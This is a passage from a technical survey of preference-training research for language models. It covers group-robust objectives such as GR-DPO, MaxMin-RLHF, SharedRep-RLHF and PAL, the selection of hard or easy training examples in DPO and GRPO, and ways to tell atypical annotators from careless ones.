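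The weights $\mu_g$ can be population shares or equal for all groups. The parameter $\chi$ runs from 0, which gives a weighted average, to 1, which gives GR-DPO. With population shares as weights, training would favor the change in the example only if $\chi$ were above 0.58. The paper leaves the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

In principle, a model that knows which group a user belongs to doesn't need to compromise between groups, because it can give each one its own best responses. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for a given reward function and a fully flexible model, the policy that is best for the worst-served group is the same one that ordinary training aims for. GR-DPO produces a tie in the 80/20 example only if the model can't tell the groups apart. The choice of objective matters when the model is too limited, or the data too scarce, to serve every group well.

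They tested GR-DPO on simulated data with 300 preference pairs, two groups and 20 runs:

| Setting | Result for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| One group has 20% of the data, both equally hard to learn | GR-DPO slightly better than weighting by size |
| Equal sizes, one group harder to learn | GR-DPO better than plain DPO; weighting by size changes nothing |
| Unequal sizes and unequal difficulty | GR-DPO clearly better than both |

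Under the formulas in the main version of this simulation, both groups value the same actions. The features that describe the actions come in a different order for each group, but the model has only one set of weights for both. This resembles unusual phrasing more than unusual taste. In a second version, the features are the same but the groups value them differently, so they want different things. GR-DPO still made the smallest errors for the worst-served group when one group was harder to learn. But GR-IPO, a variant with a squared loss, chose worse actions for the worst-served group than ordinary IPO did. The simulations compare only worst-group results, so they don't show whether the larger group gained or lost.

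The test on real opinions used GR-IPO rather than GR-DPO. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to predict how people in five countries answered survey questions. The preferred answer in each pair was the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. There were 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan.

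Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than IPO did, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. Two of the five countries, labeled groups 2 and 5, were already behind before preference training, and GR-IPO gave them more weight and the other three less. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these two are Egypt and Japan, and Japan was behind despite supplying the most data.

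Ramesh and colleagues measured results for the better-served countries, but they don't claim that those results improved. The gap can narrow because results for the better-served countries get worse. The researchers also didn't train a model on one country's answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether one country's answers improved predictions for another. Because each label records a country's most popular answer, the data leave out the answers of people who disagree with most of their compatriots.

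### A separate reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats the groups as having nothing in common. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe how it works. The developer first trains a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ on that group's own pairs. Reinforcement learning then looks for the language model $\pi$ that solves

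$$\max_\pi \min_u \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big\}$$

where the KL term measures how far the model has moved from the reference model $\pi_0$. GR-DPO protects the group whose choices the model predicts worst, while MaxMin-RLHF protects the group that likes the responses least.

The method does badly when that group is also small, because the group's reward model is trained on little data. The bound on the reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs from that group. If a minority supplies 100 pairs out of 10,000, its bound is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. Reinforcement learning then optimizes for a poor estimate of what the minority wants. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, on movie reviews, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came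 close to the majority's.

Scores are also hard to compare between groups. Adding five points to all of one group's scores doesn't change the choices its reward model predicts, since those depend only on differences between scores. But it can change which group appears worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues make the comparison well defined by restricting the form of the reward function, so which group appears worst off depends partly on an assumption that can't be tested with the preference pairs.

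### Learning shared traits from everyone's pairs

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the goal of helping the worst-off group but assumes that all groups care about the same few traits in different proportions. The reward for group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\,w_u$$

- $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe the prompt and response, taken from a language model.
- $B$ is a table that turns those numbers into scores for $K$ traits. All groups share it.
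- $w_u$ gives group $u$'s weight on each trait. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

Suppose the traits are brevity and cheerfulness. A majority that wants only brevity has weights of 1 and 0, while a minority that cares mostly about cheerfulness might have 0.3 and 0.7. If $d$ is 1,000, a separate reward model has to learn 1,000 numbers from the minority's pairs. With shared traits, everyone's pairs help estimate $B$, and only one number has to be estimated from the minority's pairs alone, because the second weight follows from the first.

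Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for every group that shrinks as the inverse square root of the *total* number of pairs. This can't be right for arbitrarily small groups. If the minority supplied a single pair, we could learn from unlimited majority data which traits exist, but not how much the minority cares about each. They also prove that, with enough data, sharing beats separate reward models by at least a minimum amount. That minimum is proportional to the probability of the rarest prompt, which is practically zero for a chatbot.

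Even if we accept the first bound, pooling helps the minority much more than the majority. With 9,900 pairs from the majority and 100 from the minority, pooling cuts the minority's bound by 90% and the majority's by 0.5%. The majority could gain more if the minority's pairs were unusually informative. For example, if typical users' favorite replies are nearly always both longer and more accurate, we can't tell from their choices which quality they like. Pairs from people who prefer short, accurate replies could help separate the effects of length and accuracy, if both groups value accuracy equally.

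The experiments used simulated groups and automatic scores:

- **Movie reviews.** The majority wants brevity. The minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity.
- **School math.** The majority's score is 80% brevity and 20% correctness. The minority's is 80% step-by-step "Socratic" explanation and 20% correctness.
- **Dialogue.** The majority's score is 70% harmlessness and 30% helpfulness. The minority wants only helpfulness.

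The conference paper reports only the minority's results, but a longer version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also gives the majority's. Each cell shows the average score with MaxMin-RLHF, then with SharedRep-RLHF:

| Task | Minority share | Minority's score | Majority's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.445 → 0.693 |
| | 5% | 0.628 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.670 |
| | 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 0.592 → 0.767 |
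| | 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 0.523 → 0.750 |
| School math | 1% | 0.239 → 0.310 | 0.405 → 0.598 |
| | 5% | 0.137 → 0.288 | 0.687 → 0.609 |
| | 10% | 0.194 → 0.293 | 0.574 → 0.587 |
| | 15% | 0.317 → 0.277 | 0.538 → 0.530 |
| | 20% | 0.296 → 0.270 | 0.522 → 0.599 |
| Dialogue | 1% | −0.038 → 0.017 | −0.119 → −0.329 |
| | 10% | −0.057 → −0.030 | −0.221 → −0.244 |

The minority's score rose in nine of the 11 settings and the majority's in seven. Both rose in six, including all four movie-review settings. Mukherjee and colleagues write that the majority's math scores held steady or improved in every setting, but the score fell from 0.687 to 0.609 with a 5% minority.

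A second measure is less favorable to the majority. It is the share of responses that outscored those of a reference model trained on the true scores. For movie reviews with a 5% minority, this share fell from 34% to 15% by the majority's standard, even though the majority's average score rose.

The majority's gains are not good evidence that minority feedback helped them. The largest gain, from 0.445 to 0.693, came when the minority supplied only 1% of the data, too little to have taught the model much about brevity. More likely, MaxMin-RLHF had been optimizing a badly estimated minority reward at the majority's expense, and SharedRep-RLHF estimated that reward better. Isolating the transfer would have required training the shared reward model with and without the minority's pairs and comparing its predictions for the majority.

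The scores may also vary a lot between training runs. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's math score was higher with 1% of the data than with 5%.

### Finding groups without labels

SharedRep-RLHF needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, or at least a way to cluster them. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, do without such labels. During reinforcement learning, a classifier sorts the model's responses into two groups, chosen to make the difference between the groups' average rewards as large as possible. The language model then trains to maximize

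$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \times \text{variance between the groups' rewards}$$

The two steps alternate, so the classifier repeatedly searches for new weaknesses. In practice, one group contains easy cases, where rewards rise quickly, and the other contains hard ones.

The method also adjusts the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, making it stronger for responses that are more likely to belong to the easy group. This lets the model explore more freely where it performs badly and makes it harder to exploit flaws in the reward model where it already scores well.

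Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on conversations and summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each method's responses better than those from PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with the usual penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of wins, then losses, and the rest were ties.

| Method | Harmful requests | Ordinary help | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
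| Group invariant learning, usual penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |
| Adaptive penalty only | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |
| Group DRO on the inferred groups | 31.0 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 13.6 | 25.9 / 22.8 |

Human judges also preferred the full method to PPO on all three tasks, by similar margins. The full method's margin was larger than group DRO's on every task, but the adaptive penalty may explain part of the difference. If the group DRO runs used the usual penalty, it is fairer to compare them with the second row. In that comparison, group DRO did better on harmful requests and worse on the other two tasks.

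Performance also depended on $\lambda$. The best value was 0.01, and at 1 the full method lost to PPO more often than it won on harmful requests and summaries. A model can reduce the variance by doing worse on easy cases, and training with a large $\lambda$ favors this more strongly.

These results are encouraging for average performance, since GPT-4 judged responses to the whole range of test prompts. But Zheng and colleagues didn't report separate win rates for easy and hard cases, so we can't tell whether responses to the easy ones improved. They also didn't measure results for majority and minority users. Their groups consist of responses, not people, and a single reward model scores all of them. If that model gives the 356-word necklace reply a higher score, the classifier can't detect the people who want 53 words.

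### What other people's feedback tells us about a newcomer

A method that learns about individuals can test transfer more directly, by trying to predict the choices of someone who supplied no training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each person as a blend of a few typical tastes, which they call prototypes. In one version, the reward for person $i$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = f(y)^\top \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,g_k(x)$$

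The function $f$ turns a response into a list of features, $g_k$ describes the preferences that prototype $k$ represents for responses to prompt $x$, and $w_{ik}$ is person $i$'s weight on prototype $k$. The structure resembles SharedRep-RLHF, but each person has their own weights. For a new user, the developer freezes $f$ and the prototypes and learns only the user's $K$ weights from a few comparisons.

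For a simplified version of the model, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error for new users that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where $D$ is the number of features, $N$ is the number of people in the training data and $m$ is the number of comparisons from the newcomer. Other people's feedback shrinks only the first term and the newcomer's own feedback only the second, much like the two terms in Rolf's formula. This is more plausible than a bound that depends only on the total, but it is very loose. With 1,000 features, the first term stays above one until the training data include about a million people.

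In practice, the method needed far less data. Chen and colleagues used a set of Reddit summaries with artificial preferences, in which a majority of people like longer summaries and a minority like shorter ones. They gave PAL ten comparisons from each new user and measured how often it predicted the person's other choices:

| Method | People in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
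| Personalized DPO, separate settings for each person | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Personalized DPO, five clusters of people | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

With 20 comparisons from each newcomer, PAL predicted their choices about as well as those of people it had trained on.

PAL learns from each new user's ten comparisons, whereas personalized DPO ignores them and treats all new users alike, so PAL's 36-point lead doesn't measure how much other people's feedback helped. A better baseline would learn from those ten comparisons alone. It might do very well on this task, because anyone who sees a person pick the shorter summary ten times can guess that they prefer shorter ones. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can quickly infer a new user's preferences once a shared model exists, but weaker evidence that the shared model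 was needed.

The accuracy figures also average over both groups, so they don't show whether the majority gained from the minority's choices. Only one trait varied, so the majority had little to gain. For example, feedback from people who like short summaries doesn't help predict what length someone who likes long ones will prefer.

The benefit of modeling separate tastes is harder to see in real people's preferences. PAL predicted choices between AI-generated images with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the earlier model even with a single prototype, which represents everyone as having the same taste. They suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the real differences. When they added artificial differences by tinting some images red or blue and assigning each person a favorite color, PAL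 reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward model.

PAL can help a new user only if some blend of the prototypes fits that person. If one prototype represents a preference for long summaries and the other a preference for short ones, the model can represent anyone in between, but not someone who wants the summary as a table. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive. The first users of each kind would still have to supply most of the feedback themselves.

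## Should preference and reinforcement training keep the hardest examples?

A developer who has collected feedback from atypical users may still discard much of it before training. One method for choosing preference pairs removes those hardest for a model, and its inventors report large gains. A paper published six months later recommends nearly the opposite for reinforcement learning, where a developer who has the budget for only a tenth of the prompts should pick the hardest tenth.

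### Dropping the hardest preference pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse. They first checked that difficulty was consistent across training runs. The order in which models learned to rank each of 300 test pairs correctly was similar across different training subsets and random seeds.

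Tracking that sequence for a whole dataset would be expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper score:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Discard the pairs with the highest average loss and train on the rest, from easy to hard.

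In the main experiments they discarded half of UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from GPT-4. A language model then compared the trained models' answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table shows how often the trained models won, with and without a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers:

| Model and measure | Before DPO | DPO on all pairs | DPO, suspect labels flipped | Selective DPO |
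|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, win rate | 6.2% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 8.4% | 15.1% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 4.6% | 15.5% | 15.9% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 6.2% | 18.2% | 19.1% | 24.9% |

The win rate rose by 16 points for Mistral and nearly 10 for Llama, which the paper summarizes as 9–16%. The scores for plain DPO come from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain. But in matched runs with four models, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving the hard ones out.

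A rerun a year later had mixed results. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used a newer judge, so their scores aren't comparable with those above. Each cell gives the win rate, then the length-controlled win rate:

| Starting model and data | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8% / 9.4% | 30.4% / 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7% / 5.1% | 5.5% / 3.9% |
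| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6% / 2.4% | 5.6% / 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 12.2% / 2.9% | 5.2% / 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.3% / 19.5% | 1.1% / 3.3% |

In the first row, the win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, which suggests that the model won mostly by writing more. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses, which are worse for users who want the 53-word necklace reply. The 1.1% score in the last row is so low that it may reflect a failed training run more than the method's merits.

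### Mislabeled or too difficult?

Hard pairs might do harm simply because their labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't prevent the decline. But flipping every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If a quarter were wrong, flipping would leave three quarters wrong.

A better test is in the fourth column of the first table, where the researchers flipped only the labels that a separate reward model disagreed with. Flipping them gained less than a point, so the errors that a reward model can detect explain little of the harm.

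They also considered whether the sudden change from easy pairs to hard ones was causing the model's poor performance. Neither mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch nor changing the learning rate made a difference.

Their explanation is that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Argilla, a carefully curated set of about 7,000 pairs. They estimated that the best results came from using the easiest 64% of the pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters (3B), 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. Difficulty scores from a 3B model were also somewhat less useful for training a 7B model than the 7B model's own scores.

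If the best share of data to keep continued to rise by about eight percentage points with each doubling in model size, a model with around 70 billion parameters would do best with all the data. Three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for this forecast. Larger models might also be better at ignoring bad labels, which would produce the same trend.

The pairs that Gao and colleagues print from Argilla suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response answers a plain question with giggling baby talk. Near the difficulty level where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks require a skill, such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. The researchers consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabeled. In one, the preferred response is an enthusiastic answer about the World Cup and the rejected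 one is a plain "Yes." Someone who enjoys enthusiastic answers would have made the same choice, so the label may not be a mistake.

### Keeping the hardest prompts

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, studied GRPO on tasks with checkable answers. They measured difficulty by having the untrained model attempt each prompt five or ten times. Then they trained on the easiest tenth of the prompts, the hardest tenth, a tenth of medium difficulty or a random tenth. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K (a set of school math problems) and on a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them:

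| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | +3.5 | +26.7 | +34.2 | +29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | +8.3 | +24.3 | +39.4 | +34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 (14B) | +14.9 | +28.5 | +37.3 | +36.2 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −3.2 | +13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-14B | +3.2 | +10.1 | +22.4 | +12.5 |
| Swapped objects, Phi-4 (14B) | +29.6 | +28.8 | +32.8 | +28.8 |

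The explanation lies in how GRPO learns. The model answers each prompt several times, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Standard GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Pikus and colleagues describe a version without the division by $s$.) Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so there is no better answer to move toward.

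If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, the chance that their rewards differ is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The formula gives the same chance for a prompt at 10% as for one at 90%, but training raises $p$. As the model improves, a prompt that starts at 10% passes through the middle range, where rewards differ most often, while one that starts at 90% is soon answered correctly every time. When Qwen3-4B trained on GSM8K, the rewards within a group differed in 34% of training steps with the hardest prompts, 19% with random ones and 4% with the easiest.

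The results support avoiding easy prompts more strongly than they support choosing hard ones. On GSM8K, the hardest prompts beat the easiest by 22 to 31 points but beat random selection by only about 1 to 5. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, even the easiest prompts brought a gain of 36.5 points, and the hardest beat random selection by one point. On the swapped-objects task, the hardest prompts beat random selection by 4 to 15 points, but a tenth of that task's training set is about 12 prompts, and the test set has only 125.

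Pikus and colleagues also report that training on the hardest prompts improved results on a much more difficult math competition, while no other selection of prompts did. The test had 15 questions, and a question counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Qwen3-4B solved five questions before training and six after training on the hardest prompts.

### Undecided or contradicted

A preference pair can be hard in two ways. The model may be unable to choose between the responses, or it may confidently favor the one that the annotator rejected. The table uses the scaled gap from the DPO loss, which is the preferred response's implied reward minus the rejected one's:

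| Scaled gap | What the model favors | DPO loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The preferred response | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | Neither | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | The rejected response | 2.13 | 0.88 |

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. A footnote confirms that the method ranks gaps by signed value, so −2 counts as smaller than 0. The method therefore starts with the pairs whose labels most contradict the model's implicit rewards, and reaches pairs with gaps near zero only after those run out. This differs from the paper's description of the selected pairs as boundary cases in which the model is uncertain, which suggests gaps near zero.

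Their theoretical argument assumes that gaps are never negative, in which case a gap of zero gives the largest update weight. If gaps can be negative, the weight keeps rising toward 1 as the contradiction grows.

Negative gaps are probably common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model agreed with the recorded preference on only 70–80% of pairs. If the model that Qi and colleagues used to compute gaps disagreed even half as often, every pair in the smallest 10% would have a negative gap.

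Qi and colleagues' method conflicts directly with Selective DPO. A pair's loss depends only on its gap, so for a given model the pairs with the smallest signed gaps also have the highest losses. Qi and colleagues therefore keep the pairs that Gao and colleagues would discard first, yet both report success on UltraFeedback.

The small-gap method had more modest success. Training on the selected tenth of UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 19.5%, against 16.8% for the full set and 17.5% for a random tenth. After correction for length, the selected tenth and the full set tied at 18.4%. The researchers also trained reward models on four datasets. Their selection had higher overall accuracy than a random tenth on all four, but beat the full data on only one. On the Skywork data, the selection gave 61% accuracy on reasoning questions, compared with 84% for the full set and 63% for a random tenth.

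The two methods may both work because they use different models to rank the pairs. Gao and colleagues use models trained on part of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that goes against the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues use a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training elsewhere, so a negative gap marks a pair that goes against what their model learned there, and the label may well be right. Qi and colleagues' comparison can't settle this, because the baseline they call SDPO and credit to Gao and colleagues selects pairs by large margins and low reward-model uncertainty. Selective DPO also favors large margins, since those pairs have the lowest losses, but it doesn't use a reward model's uncertainty.

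*P²-DPO* (2026) describes a filter that treats the two kinds of hard pair differently when training a model that handles images. The filter keeps the middle 95% of pairs by signed margin, which removes the most strongly contradicted pairs and the most obvious ones but keeps the undecided pairs.

In a test on sexism detection, *RA-DPO* (2026) tried to keep pairs whose labels the untrained model contradicted, while avoiding bad labels. It used only pairs on which at least five sixths of the annotators agreed, and ranked them by how confident the model was in the opposite label. A random draw with the same mix of labels did just as well as picking the hardest pairs. Nearly all the confident errors were on items labeled sexist, so picking hard pairs had mostly changed how often the model called an item sexist.

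### How hard is too hard?

When answers can be checked, wrong labels are much less likely, but some prompts are still too hard to be useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on prompts of different difficulty, using GRPO. Prompts of medium difficulty gave the largest gains. Prompts that the model had failed in all eight trial attempts gave the smallest, and leaving them out produced better results than training on all the prompts.

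The researchers also trained the smaller model on one problem at a time and tested it on questions it could already solve at least sometimes. This comes close to measuring how training on hard examples affects performance on ordinary ones. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy. Some of the hardest problems also helped, but many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below its starting level.

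One cause was lucky answers. In one case, the model got the full reward for answering a geometry problem with just the correct number, 40, and no reasoning. GRPO gives lucky answers more weight when correct answers are rare. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are right.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Pikus and colleagues, who measured difficulty using stronger models on school math. A model that solves a prompt 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the model could probably solve many of their hardest prompts some of the time. The mixed rewards in a third of the training steps show that it could solve at least some of them.

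Difficulty also changes during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems while a 1.5B model trained on the full set. Of the 270 that began at medium difficulty, only 56 were still there at the end. The researchers therefore tried re-estimating difficulty as training went on and updating the model only on prompts in a chosen range:

| Prompts used | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
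|---|---|
| All | 64.4% |
| 3–5 of 8 answers correct, throughout | 64.5% |
| Rising in steps to 2–4 of 8 correct | 65.9% |
| Rising further to 1–3 of 8 correct | 64.1% |

The differences are small, but in all three runs results improved with moderately hard prompts and then worsened with harder ones. A fixed order from easy to hard, based on the model's abilities before training, reached 65.2%, so most of the benefit didn't require constant re-estimation. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) similarly reports that easier prompts bring larger gains early on and harder ones become more useful once progress stalls.

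### The same examples with a different training method

Hard examples that do harm under one training method can be useful under another. Pang and colleagues treated a pair of responses as harder when their ratings were closer. When they trained on 5,000 pairs at a time, DPO did worse the closer the ratings were. One reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two implied rewards. When the two responses are similar, training can widen that difference by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

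Their alternative uses DPO only for pairs with clearly different ratings. For the rest, it uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% for plain DPO to 14.4%. It also beat discarding the close pairs on that measure. But the win rate on a second benchmark of difficult requests fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, and applying fine-tuning to more of the pairs made the results worse.

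The choice of method matters in reinforcement learning too. *Beyond Variance* (2026) describes training a model on two math prompts, one easy and one hard, with a reweighted form of GRPO. On some measures, this model beat one trained with ordinary GRPO on 1,209 prompts. Ordinary GRPO on the same two prompts did consistently worse than the reweighted version.

Choosing examples carefully sometimes brings little benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of DPO in which the model keeps generating new responses for a judge to compare. The selection method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward in either direction. This did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round of training took about 20 times as long. It prevented some collapses in general ability with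 one 2B model, but much less so with stronger models.

All their models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they leave open what happens at 70 billion and above. The experiments by Gao's and Pikus's teams stopped at 14 billion. The leading chatbots of 2026 are far larger, so any cutoff from these papers would need retesting on a larger model.

### Whose feedback gets dropped?

None of these studies measures whether the pairs a filter drops as hard come disproportionately from minority users. Most couldn't, because the preferences in datasets such as UltraFeedback come from a language model's ratings, not from identifiable people.

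Discarding the hardest examples is likely to remove minority preferences when people want different things. Suppose 100 preference pairs cover necklace-style questions, 90 from people who prefer long replies and 10 from people who prefer short ones. If nothing in the prompt shows who is asking, models trained on random halves of this data will learn to favor long replies, and all 10 minority pairs will have higher losses than any majority pair. Discarding the half with the highest losses then removes all 10 minority pairs and 40 of the 90 majority pairs. The model can still learn the majority's preference from the remaining 50 pairs, but it has no examples of the minority's preference.

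Extra capacity doesn't give a model information about who is asking, so the rise from 64% to 81% is encouraging mainly for people who want what others want but express it unusually.

Even for them, a filter can remove a whole kind of request. The translation into Filipino had a correct label but sat near the cutoff, so a small change in the threshold would decide whether pairs like it stay in. Filtering can lower math scores sharply. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K after Selective DPO with half the data and 28.6% with 60% of the data, compared with 30.4% after plain DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of math pairs and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models also scored one to six points lower on math than with plain DPO. If a language or dialect were as concentrated among the hard pairs as math seems to be, results for its speakers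 could fall just as much, and a benchmark of mostly ordinary English requests wouldn't show it.

Hard-prompt selection under GRPO is more promising for unusual phrasing. A program can check the answer to the "s3v3n" prompt, and if a model gets it right three times out of eight, the prompt is close to ideal for training. The necklace question has no answer that a program can check, so a developer would have to score the replies with a reward model. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices would reward the long reply no matter who asked.

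## How can an atypical user be told apart from a careless one?

A single label can't show whether someone wanted the reply they chose or clicked without reading, just as one unusual example can't show whether more like it will follow. Discarding the ten short-reply pairs from the necklace data would do no harm if the people behind them had clicked without reading, but it would erase their preference if they really wanted 53 words.

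Labels from other people don't show whether a user is atypical or careless either. Suppose four people judge a pair of replies and exactly one picks the short one. This will happen 41% of the time if everyone prefers the long reply but clicks the wrong button 20% of the time, and just as often if nobody misclicks but 20% of people prefer the short reply.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. When each person labels a pair of replies once, anonymously, and must choose one, an even split could come from three different populations. Everyone might be answering at random, half might firmly prefer one reply and half the other, or nobody might have a preference. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalize in the second and ask for more information in the third, but no analysis of these labels can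 distinguish the cases.

### Asking the same question twice

Two annotators might each disagree with the majority on 40% of pairs, so majority voting would overrule them equally often. But when they see the same pairs again some weeks later, the first might give the same answer 95% of the time and the second only 55%.

To estimate how much of their dissent is real, suppose that an annotator answers attentively with probability $a$ and otherwise picks at random, and that attentive answers never change. Two answers to the same question then match with probability

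$$a^2 + \frac{1-a^2}{2} = \frac{1+a^2}{2}$$

because they always match if both are attentive and match half the time otherwise. We can solve this for $a$, and then work out how often the annotator's real preference must differ from the majority's to produce 40% disagreement:

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeat | 95% | 55% |
| Attentive answers | 95% | 32% |
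| Pairs on which they really disagree with the majority | 39% | 18% |
| Share of dissenting labels that came from attentive answers | 94% | 15% |

A developer who removed both annotators for disagreeing too often would lose a very reliable one. Repeating twenty pairs is usually enough to tell them apart. If passing requires at least 16 matching answers, the careless annotator would pass only 2% of the time and the atypical one would almost never fail. Five repeats are too few, since the careless annotator would match on at least four of them about a quarter of the time.

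The same comparison works for a whole population. Saravanan and colleagues show that we can measure lasting disagreement by how much more often two people disagree with each other than one person disagrees with themselves. If 60% of people choose the long reply, two random people will disagree 48% of the time. Lasting differences account for 43 of those 48 points if people contradict themselves 5% of the time, but only three if they do so 45% of the time. To find out how many people have no preference, the developer also has to let them say so.

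Real people can be much less consistent than the first annotator. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people chose between chatbot replies to their own past questions. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. Many of the choices were probably close, but the formula above doesn't distinguish close choices from careless ones, so it implies that these people answered at random 40% of the time. A developer who required 95% consistency would probably remove many careful people.

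The order of the replies in a repeated pair matters too, because someone who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same and perfectly inconsistent if it were reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes annotators who saw repeated pairs in reversed order after a long delay, along with "catch items" in which both responses were identical. On a five-point scale, no repeated rating moved by more than one point. But these annotators were rating how similar two responses were, which may be easier to judge consistently than which one they prefer.

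Repeating a question also can't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of annotators who have to judge whether a chatbot's response is safe but also react to the user's request. They would probably do the same if asked again.

Working conditions could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that stressful work shifts what annotators prefer. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their judgments could shift together, so they would agree with one another and with their own earlier answers. The paper has no data showing that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to repeat questions on a different day and under different conditions.

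### What the other signals can show

Developers can also look at other information about each label. The table shows what we would expect from three kinds of annotator who often disagree with the majority:

| Signal | Clicks at random | Has an unusual taste | Misreads the task |
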